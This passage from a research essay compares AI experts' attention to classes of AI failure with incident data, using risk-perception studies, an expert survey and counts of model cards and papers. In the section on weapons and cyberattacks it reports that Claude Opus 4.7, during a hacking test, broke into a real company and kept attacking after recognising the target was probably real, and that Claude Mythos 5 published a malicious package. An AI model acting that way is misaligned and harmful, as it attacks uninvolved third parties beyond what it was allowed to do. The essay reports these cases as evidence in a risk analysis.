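share choosing cause A = deaths recalled from A / (deaths recalled from A + deaths recalled from B)

For instance, if a group remembered 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, about 75% of people should say heart attacks kill more.

Hertwig and colleagues tested the predictions on about 30,000 choices by German participants, using the 1978 causes of death as well as sets of cancers and infections. Personal recall and the mental record each predicted choices best in five of 14 comparisons and tied in another. Familiarity was best in the other three, and broad categories did worst. Recall explained mistakes much better than the mental record, which could never predict that most people would choose wrongly. Most participants chose the wrong answer for 199 pairs, and recall correctly predicted this for 162 of them. But recall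 also predicted that most people would be wrong on 74 pairs that most got right.

Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether the primary bias is really a bias. When estimates follow the truth imperfectly, estimates for very common and very rare causes tend to be less extreme than the true figures, which is called regression to the mean. Likewise, causes with extreme estimates tend to have less extreme true figures. In the German data, people seemed to overestimate rare causes when the researchers predicted estimates from true frequencies, but to underestimate them when the researchers predicted true frequencies from estimates. Random error may therefore explain much of the primary bias, though the two patterns weren't perfectly symmetrical.

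Another explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how it makes them feel, so a cause that inspires more dread seems more common. Pachur and colleagues compared this explanation with personal recall in two studies of Swiss students. One study used 24 cancers and had 33 students, and the other used the 1978 causes of death and had 85. The table shows how often each explanation predicted the students' choices, counting only pairs for which both yielded a prediction. For the questions about money, the researchers inferred choices from how much the students would spend to prevent one death from each cause.

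| Question | Personal recall | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more people? | 74% | 54% |
| Which cancer deserves more money to prevent one death? | 60% | 62% |
| Which of the 1978 causes kills more people? | 82% | 77% |
| Which of the 1978 causes deserves more money to prevent one death? | 78% | 75% |
| Which of the 1978 causes is the higher risk? | 79% | 77% |

Recall explained answers to questions about frequency clearly better than dread did, but the differences on the other questions were too small to show which explanation was better. The wording of a survey, including one of AI experts, may therefore affect how much dread influences the answers.

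Students often couldn't compare two causes of death by recalling people they knew, because most knew nobody who had died of either. For cancers, recall could distinguish between the two in only about a quarter of the pairs. In the study of the 1978 causes, about a third of participants seemed to try recall first and, when it didn't help, go by how much they dreaded each cause. Another third seemed to combine recall and dread. Adding deaths remembered from news, films and novels made the predictions worse.

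That last result conflicts with the usual account of the 1978 study, which is that dramatic news distorts people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues had cited strong evidence for this account. Even after allowing for actual death rates, people's estimates correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the deaths reported in two American newspapers. They added that public opinion could also influence the press.

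Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked whether the pattern held up in later data by analysing the 1978 estimates alongside two later sets, from Germany and Switzerland. Pachur classed 22 causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, as dramatic, and 17, such as diabetes and asthma, as undramatic, then compared each cause's rank by actual deaths with its rank in people's estimates and in the media.

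The media gave too much weight to dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people's estimates did so only in the 1978 data. Pachur's Bayes factors, a kind of likelihood ratio, favoured a bias towards dramatic causes by about 8 to 1 in the 1978 estimates, but favoured no such bias by about 7 to 1 across the three datasets together. Deaths among people the participants knew predicted their estimates in all three datasets, while media coverage did so only in 1978.

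Pachur's method could miss some errors, because an estimate can be far too high without changing a cause's rank. The samples were also small, and the later ones came from different countries and decades, so the original result may still have been true of Oregon in the 1970s. Still, the evidence that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic deaths is much weaker than readers would expect for such a well-known claim.

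These findings fit the idea that AI experts give extra weight to failures they have encountered themselves, but are not a direct test of it. Recalling deaths among friends and relatives helped people judge causes of death fairly well because those friends and relatives die of roughly the same things as everyone else. An AI researcher's colleagues are probably much less typical of the people AI systems harm.

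### When experience makes experts accurate

Some experts judge probabilities very well. Wright and colleagues cite studies that found good calibration among bridge players and people forecasting interest rates, and especially among weather forecasters, who get detailed feedback. Studies of clinical psychologists and maize judges found poor calibration. An earlier review by Bolger and Wright found good performance in six studies of experts and poor performance in nine.

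Bolger and Wright argued that experts do well when the task meets two conditions. It must resemble their normal work and let them express the answer in a familiar way. It must also be learnable, meaning experts have relevant data and find out whether their earlier judgments were right.

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of a risk. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which one group estimated that influenza kills 393 of every 100,000 people who catch it. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their answers implied a death rate of 6 per 100,000.

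Experience alone doesn't teach people to judge probabilities well. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found them no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur. According to Wright and colleagues, the researchers' explanation was that dealers have no reason to pay attention to these frequencies.

Feedback can also mislead. A busy waiter who expects a customer to tip badly may give that customer poor service, receive a small tip and conclude that the prediction was right. The waiter never learns what good service would have earned. Even accurate feedback is less useful if conditions change, because lessons from old cases may not apply to new ones.

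None of these studies tested AI experts, so applying the conditions to their work is an inference. People who test models for jailbreaks can make thousands of attempts and see at once whether each succeeds. This should help them learn to predict which prompts will get past a model's safeguards, at least until a new model is released. Testing teaches them much less about how often criminals will use those prompts or how much damage will follow, because the test ends before anyone could be harmed.

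Fraud and invented legal citations also provide many cases, but the feedback often reaches people other than the model's developer. A bank may learn that a customer lost money to a voice-cloning scam, or a judge may discover a false citation, without the developer ever hearing about it. Developers who do hear about a failure may change the system, which makes their experience less useful for judging the next version. Feedback on slow harms such as overreliance is even worse. Like the waiter, developers also never learn what would have happened otherwise, so they can't tell how much harm a failure they prevented would have caused.

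AI catastrophes meet none of the conditions. There are no past cases to learn from, and years without a catastrophe give almost no feedback. Knowledge of how models work may still help experts see how a disaster could happen, but that doesn't mean they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. The underwriter study is a reason to doubt that they can, because its experts had far more relevant data and still did only slightly better than students.

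Where experts can't learn from outcomes, Wright and colleagues recommend at least checking that the experts' estimates obey the laws of probability. For example, an expert who gives a 5% chance to an AI-assisted biological attack by 2030 and only a 3% chance to an AI-assisted attack of any kind by then fails this check, because the second category includes the first. Estimates that pass can still be inaccurate.

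## Which AI failures get too much or too little attention?

Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts what they worry about in a three-round survey that followed the Delphi method. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings in writing. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings alongside the anonymous explanations, and could revise their own ratings. The November round repeated the October one. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

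The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations keep doing what they already do. In the other, they also take practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under current practices.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | 95% interval | Chance with practical safeguards |
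|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation (AI concentrates wealth and control) | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for most experts being wrong in the same direction. All five intervals overlap, so even the ranking by chance of catastrophe is uncertain. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices.

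The panel's definition of a catastrophe covered mass deaths, huge financial losses, and damage such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already seemed to cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. They cite an estimate for cybercrime worldwide. Scams that cost $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe if an expert added up losses over five years, but not if the expert pictured a single disaster.

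Nobody can score these forecasts before 2030. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chances of catastrophes by that year at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

The panel's stated concerns were more spread out. After weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choices were power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

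The severity scale may partly explain why overreliance ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. The scale's ten kinds of harm leave out psychological harm and the loss of skills, so it is hard to rate the harm to someone who withdraws from friends because of a companion chatbot. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Overreliance's low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that experts think it is harmless.

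### What developers and researchers write about

Rao and colleagues sorted the risks in developers' model cards, the risks in researchers' frameworks, and 869 incidents into the seven MIT domains. The last two columns of the table show each group's share of attention to a domain divided by that domain's share of incidents. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and 0.2 means the domain's share of attention is a fifth of its share of incidents.

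| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents | Developers' ratio | Researchers' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% | 1.6 | – |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% | 1.5 | – |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
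| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% | under 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 0.3 | 3.5 |

The researchers' remaining 40% covers discrimination and system failures together. Those two domains made up 51% of incidents, so their combined ratio is 0.8.

Some of the ratios depend on few cases. The 2% for human–computer interaction represents only about 17 incidents. For misuse, the gap between researchers and incidents is five percentage points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about one to nine points given sampling error alone.

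Labelling errors could also affect the comparison. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sorted the model cards and the incidents, while people sorted the frameworks. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the frameworks, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. In 32 cases, it labelled as misuse something people had put in another domain. If it made the same error with incidents, the shortfall in researchers' attention to misuse may be smaller than it looks.

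The largest shares in the developers' column may also reflect the form developers fill in. Many model cards have a section headed with words such as "bias", "risks" and "limitations", and Rao and colleagues searched for these words to find the relevant text. A developer who sees that heading will probably write something about both bias and limitations, even if neither seems likely to hurt anyone. A mention in a model card doesn't show that the developer thinks a harm is probable, and the heading makes mentions an especially poor measure of this in the two domains where developers' ratios are highest.

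Broad domains can hide differences within them. In the privacy and security domain, leaks of private information and attacks on AI systems each received 6% of researchers' total attention. Leaks made up 7% of incidents and attacks only 1%, so the ratio of attention to incidents is about 0.9 for leaks and 6 for attacks.

Developers' attention to different risks changed between 2022 and 2024. Misuse's share of the risks in model cards quadrupled, and the share for privacy and security grew sixfold. The share for misinformation fell to a third of its earlier level, and discrimination overtook system failures as the most common domain. Rao and colleagues link the growth in misuse and privacy risks to the spread of models that handle images and other media as well as text.

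Mentions of misuse grew from a small base. Their share rose fourfold to 4%, so it started at about 1%, or roughly five of the 474 distinct risk mentions in the 2022 catalogue. Meanwhile, the proportion of model cards with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%.

### Why estimates of misuse range from 22% to 57%

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* classifies 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, under malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Rao and colleagues used the same database, so the increase from their 22% needs an explanation.

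Timing probably explains most of the difference. The MIT totals imply a dataset of about 1,200 incidents, some 350 more than Rao and colleagues had in January 2025. If 57% of the extra incidents involved malicious actors, the overall share would rise from 22% to about 32%. The AI Incident Database's published labels fit this pattern, with 29% of 988 incidents classified under malicious actors.

Differences in labelling could explain the last three points. Rao and colleagues used different language models and instructions from the MIT team, so the two teams may have assigned different labels to incidents that fit more than one domain, such as a faked video of a politician.

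With the MIT figure of 35%, the ratio for misuse falls to 0.1 for developers and 0.5 for researchers. But judging model cards from mid-2024 by later incidents would be unfair. The later data are a better test of the expert panel, which met in late 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that by then, fraud's share of incidents had been rising since 2021.

### What safety papers study

Published papers are another measure of attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. To avoid counting joint work twice, the study divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI,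 for example, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasive". These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, spam and phishing, compared with eight from companies. Papers on errors such as hallucinations, where a model makes up facts, were more evenly divided, with 28 from universities and 24 from companies.

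The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, and safety and reliability made up only 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The search could also miss relevant work, because its listed keywords include "phishing" but not "fraud", "scam" or "deepfake". The sample favours text models, although faked video is the most common purpose of the AI systems in the MIT tracker. These counts therefore can't establish how much research deals with fraud.

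They are more informative about emotional dependence on chatbots. The search terms included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). Only 22 papers matched, 16 from universities and six from companies. Strauss and colleagues report that none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a more recent set of 2,182 safety papers, published from 2020 to 2025. Three topics account for 72% of them. Interpretability, which studies how models work internally, makes up 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, makes up 19%. Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, makes up 18%.

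These topics are methods rather than types of failure, so they can't be matched to a share of incidents. A paper on interpretability, for example, might help developers detect bias, deception or neither. About 1% of the papers (roughly 22) study people, and 0.8% (roughly 17) use data from deployed systems. Researchers who rarely study people using AI are unlikely to discover failures that depend on what those people do.

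### How much reporting bias would explain the gaps

A low ratio may mean that experts neglect a failure class or that journalists over-report it. We can calculate how uneven the reporting would have to be for the experts' attention to be correct.

Suppose that only 4% of AI failures really involve misuse, as the developers' share would suggest. The odds of a failure being misuse would then be 4 to 96, but the odds in the incident data are 22 to 78. For both to be right, a case of misuse would need to be about seven times as likely to enter the database as any other failure. In general,

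required bias = [incident share / (1 − incident share)] ÷ [attention share / (1 − attention share)]

A result below 1 means the database would have to miss that class of failure more often than others. The table shows the inverse of these results, so "4× under-recorded" means other failures would have to be four times as likely to enter the database.

| Failure class | Bias needed to justify developers' share | Bias needed to justify researchers' share | Verdict |
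|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, mostly fraud | 7× over-recorded | 1.4× over-recorded | Under-weighted by developers, probably by researchers |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities | – | – | Undecidable |
| Misinformation | 1.3× over-recorded | 2.3× over-recorded | Undecidable |
| Privacy and security | 2.8× over-recorded | 1.6× under-recorded | Under-weighted by developers, undecidable for researchers |
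| Discrimination and toxicity | 2.1× under-recorded | – | Undecidable |
| Unreliable systems | 1.9× under-recorded | – | Undecidable |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 3.4× over-recorded | 3.7× under-recorded | Under-weighted by developers, undecidable for researchers |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | at least 2× over-recorded | 5× under-recorded | Undecidable |

These verdicts compare the attention each class of failure gets with its recorded harm. How much money or time a class deserves also depends on how much anyone can do about it.

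No class of AI failure clearly gets too much attention. The classes that get the most attention relative to their recorded incidents are mostly those that incident databases record badly, so missing incidents could account for the extra attention.

### Fraud and other misuse

The case that developers neglect fraud is the strongest of the eight. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand, so their results don't depend on a language model's labels. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%, compared with 56 for hallucinations. Only 19 involved someone writing a prompt that tricked a model into misbehaving.

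Most of those harmed had not used the AI system. They included people whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that paid someone impersonating one of their executives. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found that most harmed users and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues think generative AI accounts for the difference.

Leaving fraud out of a model card may not mean that developers consider it unlikely. Someone who builds a tool for sorting documents has no reason to mention voice cloning. But developers can be vague even when the danger is obvious. Rao and colleagues quote an entry for a text-to-video model that lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces", without mentioning scams, impersonation or fake pornography.

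The expert panel rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all 24 risks. That contradicts another argument developers might make, that fraud is a problem for banks and the police.

The point about slow harms doesn't excuse developers here, because scams and deepfakes are sudden and make good news stories. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be over-reported for this reason. Over-reporting could easily explain the researchers' shortfall in Rao's data, which would take a factor of only 1.4, but it is less likely to explain the developers' sevenfold gap. Many frauds also go unreported, which would make the true gap larger.

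The panel's choices are better evidence of what researchers pay attention to than the older frameworks are. Fraud wasn't among the panel's top five concerns, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. Since each expert had three choices, fraud received no more than about 7% of all choices, but it made up 20% of the 988 incidents labelled in the AI Incident Database. The panel did rate banks and insurers as highly vulnerable to scams.

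The experts may have ranked fraud lower because a typical scam does less damage than other incidents. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that malicious actors also account for a growing share of incidents that cause moderate or severe harm of more than one kind, so the growth in misuse is not limited to trivial cases. It is still unclear how the total damage from fraud compares with the damage from rarer events, which is why the verdict on researchers is only "probably".

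### Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities

The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks about 9% of its choices, although they made up only 0.6% of the labelled incidents. Their share of choices was therefore about 15 times their share of incidents, compared with at most 0.4 times for fraud. If the experts' choices were proportional to total harm, the average weapons or cyberattack incident would have to be at least 40 times as harmful as the average fraud incident.

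That requirement is modest. If a typical fraud costs $50,000, a typical cyberattack would need to cost $2 million. This 40-fold multiple would be higher if few experts chose fraud, and the calculation rests on only about six weapons and cyberattack incidents. Still, the panel's concern could be reasonable even if no catastrophe happens, and a catastrophe would justify far more concern.

The panel's members gave explicit probabilities, so the objection about mere mentions doesn't apply to them. Their estimates are hard to check because these harms are rare, not because they are especially slow. We can't tell from a few years without a disaster whether the panel's 21% is right or the true figure is much lower. Model cards don't help either, because few of the models on Hugging Face could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe.

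More cases are now appearing. From February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database added about 109 incident numbers and put five of them in a group for cybersecurity, malicious automation and model misuse. This group is broader than the MIT category because it includes spam and allegations that one company copied another's model, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

In some recent cases, AI systems themselves carried out attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its model Claude Opus 4.7 when it reportedly broke into a real company with the same web domain as a fictional target. According to the AI Incident Database, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Across four runs, it continued the attack after recognising that the target was probably real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 reportedly published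 a malicious software package that compromised a security company.

These incidents make it harder to dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculation. But they happened during tests and did limited damage, so they are weak evidence about the chance of a million deaths. We still can't tell whether this class of failure gets too much or too little attention, although its share of incidents now understates what AI systems have shown they can do.

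### Misinformation and privacy

Misinformation's share of mentions in researchers' frameworks is half its share of incidents. That alone would be moderate evidence of neglect, but the panel put false information among its five most severe risks, and more than a fifth of its members named the loss of a shared reality as a top concern. Either researchers' views changed after they wrote the frameworks, or the number of times a risk appears in a framework is a poor measure of how seriously researchers take it.

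Reporting bias could make misinformation look either too common or too rare in the database. A lawyer who cites an invented case is easy to report on, because a judge has already documented the mistake, so harms like this may be overrepresented. A gradual loss of trust in the news may be underrepresented because there is no single event to report. The evidence therefore doesn't show that either group is right.

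Privacy more clearly gets too little attention, at least from developers. It received 3% of their attention but made up 8% of incidents. Incident data probably miss many leaks, which would make the developers' shortfall larger than it appears. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems rarely disclosed them.

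A developer may have left privacy out of a model card but dealt with it in an internal document that Rao and colleagues couldn't include. That would excuse the developer's priorities, but it wouldn't help people who download the model and rely on the card. They need to know what private data the model might reveal, and the developer is usually best placed to tell them.

Researchers' attention to leaks is roughly in proportion to the share of incidents that involve leaks. Attacks on AI systems get a larger share of researchers' attention than their share of incidents, but we can't tell whether this is too much, because companies may be hiding successful attacks or preventing attacks from succeeding.

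### Bias and unreliable systems

Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of developers' risk mentions but 27% of incidents. Developers' emphasis would still be right if the database missed such cases about twice as often as others. Such undercounting is plausible for unfair decisions, because someone refused a loan may never learn that an algorithm was involved. It is less plausible for toxic output, which anyone can photograph and post online.

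Attention to bias also varies among developers. The model cards come from thousands of people who share models on Hugging Face, and many of them write about bias. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities than at the leading companies. Readers might therefore conclude that the industry pays too much attention to bias if they saw only the model cards, or too little if they saw only the companies' papers.

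AI experts seem less interested in discrimination than they are if research on AI ethics isn't counted as safety work. *Whose Safety?* identified 4,226 papers on AI ethics alongside its 2,182 safety papers. Most of the research it covers on harm to Black communities comes from studies of people and institutions, which are rare among safety papers.

Unreliability comes closest to being a failure that gets too much attention. Of the 261 incidents in the database's system-safety domain, 253 are labeled as a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the system didn't work well enough. Developers describe such faults in great detail, even when they pose little danger. In one model card, for example, developers warn about "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

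The counts can't show that developers should write less about minor errors. The objection that mentioning a failure doesn't mean judging it likely is convincing here. Model cards exist partly to tell users what a model can't do, so a long list of minor faults is useful even if none of them will cause serious harm. Minor errors are also too common and too dull to make the news, and if the database misses them about twice as often as other failures, that would be enough to justify the developers' share.

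### Overreliance

Human–computer interaction accounts for 0.6% of developers' risk mentions, 2% of incidents and 7% of researchers' risk statements. The incident share is probably too low, because growing dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news.

Developers give overreliance less attention than its share of recorded incidents, and any missing incidents would mean they neglect it even more. Researchers give it more attention than its recorded share, but missing incidents could justify that. TIME reports that incidents in this domain rose in 2025, which gives the researchers some support.

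Almost every model card leaves out a warning about treating language models as people or relying on them for medical advice, which is hard to justify. Developers have a reasonable defence, since they don't know whether someone will turn their model into a companion or a tool for summarising contracts, and the company that builds the companion makes most of the choices that encourage dependence. But 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, and the warning would apply to many of them.

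*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that most lists of AI harms include too little about children's development. In the MIT taxonomy, a fake sexual image of a pupil falls under fraud and manipulation, while a teenager's attachment to a chatbot falls under overreliance. Harm to children could therefore be common without ranking highly in any one category. The paper recommends measures beyond content filters, including age checks and audits for developmental risk.

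### Jobs, power and the environment

The gap between researchers' risk statements and incidents is widest for socioeconomic and environmental harms, which make up 18% of the statements and 4% of the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* has no more than three such incidents in any year. The panel shared the researchers' concern, giving power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards.

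Incident data are almost useless for judging this concern. If AI lowers wages across an industry, the database won't record any single pay cut as an AI incident, and it won't record a data centre's share of global warming either. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking. They may be right, but the incident count would also be low if the harms were never going to happen.

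The panel's probabilities are inconclusive. Only 34 of its members claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Developers' silence is also hard to interpret, because someone who uploads a small model can't do much about unemployment. Wage data, company ownership and electricity use would give a better test than incident reports if researchers could separate AI's effect from other influences on the economy.

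## Do experts rank familiar risks differently?

"Familiarity" can refer to several effects, and not all of them make a risk seem larger. One possible sign that experts overrate familiar risks is that developers' model cards focus on bias and technical faults, the failures that developers see most in their own work.

One effect is availability, the tendency to judge a risk as more likely when examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues note that people buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less as their memories fade. Merely discussing a danger can have a similar effect. Geneticists who publicly raised remote dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

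Familiarity can also create a sense of control. Most people think they drive better than average, and Slovic and colleagues suggest that experience encourages this belief. Bad drivers make many trips without an accident, and each safe trip seems to confirm their skill, so they may see no reason to wear a seat belt. This fits the finding that hazards seem riskier when they are new and poorly understood.

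Finally, familiarity can leave blind spots, because people list only the failures their work lets them see. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) considers how an engineer decides that a list of possible faults is complete. The engineer probably compares it with earlier lists and remembers what they left out, so a new kind of fault may go unnoticed.

If an evaluator has watched thousands of jailbreaks succeed in tests, availability bias would lead her to overestimate the harm that jailbreaks cause, while a sense of control would lead her to underestimate it because none of those she watched hurt anyone. Or she might judge jailbreaks correctly but have a blind spot for harms that don't require one, such as a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot.

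Availability and a sense of control predict opposite errors, so "familiarity" can explain any ranking unless researchers specify what the expert has experienced. An expert who remembers harm should give a higher estimate than one who remembers safe exposure. One experience can also raise the estimate for ordinary events while lowering it for extreme ones. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people on flood plains took ordinary floods seriously but couldn't imagine a larger one, and treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they could lose.

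### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested for blind spots in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

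Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, or one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The students read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have absorbed their 39% and risen to 46.8%, but according to Slovic and colleagues, it only doubled. About a fifth of the missing probability therefore went to that category, and the rest went to the three remaining causes, whose combined share rose from 53% to about 85%.

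A second study found the same result and also asked students how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. Those who saw a tree with some causes left out thought failure was less likely than those who saw the full tree.

The researchers then tried the task on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The mechanics raised "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople, which seems a little harsh, since half is much better than a fifth. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

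The experiment tests whether people are consistent, not whether they are right about cars, but its result should still concern anyone who ranks AI risks from a list. If a developer's template mentions bias and technical limitations but not fraud, an "other risks" box probably won't make up for the omission.

### How splitting a category changes its probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the basic formula:

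P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here *s* stands for support, the strength of the evidence a person sees for a description. The theory's main assumption is that a broad category usually gets less support than its parts do in total when someone lists them separately. "Homicide", for instance, gets less support than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" combined. Listing the parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or draw attention to ones they already knew.

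Suppose an expert must estimate the probability that misuse will cause next year's most damaging AI incident. If misuse has a support of 4 and "anything else" has 6, the expert gives misuse a probability of 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. Splitting either category can change this estimate even if the expert learns nothing new. If the question splits misuse into fraud (3), disinformation (2), and weapons and cyberattacks (2), and these add up fully, misuse has a support of 7 and its probability rises to 7 / (7 + 6), or 54%. Splitting "anything else" into system failures (4), privacy leaks (3) and overreliance (2) would instead reduce the probability of misuse to 4 / (4 + 9), or 31%.

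Doctors make this error with patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The other doctors saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They also gave gastroenteritis a lower probability than the first group did, 16% rather than 31%.

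One objection is that a doctor might reasonably assume a list leaves out only unlikely diagnoses, just as a student might assume that a diagram of car trouble includes the main causes. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but another of their experiments suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years, and knew that colleagues were judging the others. Only one of the outcomes could happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164%.

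Longer lists of possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students one of two descriptions of the same patient, who had a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. A longer list of AI failures might likewise lead a company to run more safety tests.

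The strength of the evidence also matters. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 students and staff at Stanford estimated the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only seven people had totals of 100% or less. Totals were higher for a course related to all four subjects, such as statistics, than for one related to none of them, such as physics. Koehler and colleagues think people examine the alternatives less closely when they see strong evidence for one possibility.

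If the same is true of AI experts, specialists will neglect other failures most when they know a lot about the ones they study. News that AI models have become more capable could also raise experts' estimates for every type of failure, even when they are asked for each type's share of the total.

The MIT taxonomy divides AI system safety into six subdomains but human–computer interaction into only two, so someone who estimates the risk of each subdomain and adds up the results will tend to give system safety a higher total. A survey that asks for the top three concerns could have the opposite problem, because people worried about system safety may split their votes among its six subdomains. *Support Theory* suggests that asking people to estimate frequencies instead of probabilities would partly help, because splitting a category then has less effect.

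### What AI experts know about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) studied whether familiarity with AI safety research is related to concern about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 AI experts took part. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

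The experts rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The table leaves out the people who knew "a little" about each one.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
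| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to reflect | 77% | 8% |

Some of the machine learning terms in the survey were also obscure. For example, 41% of the experts had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had only heard of them. Experts can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Field found that 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven agreed while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

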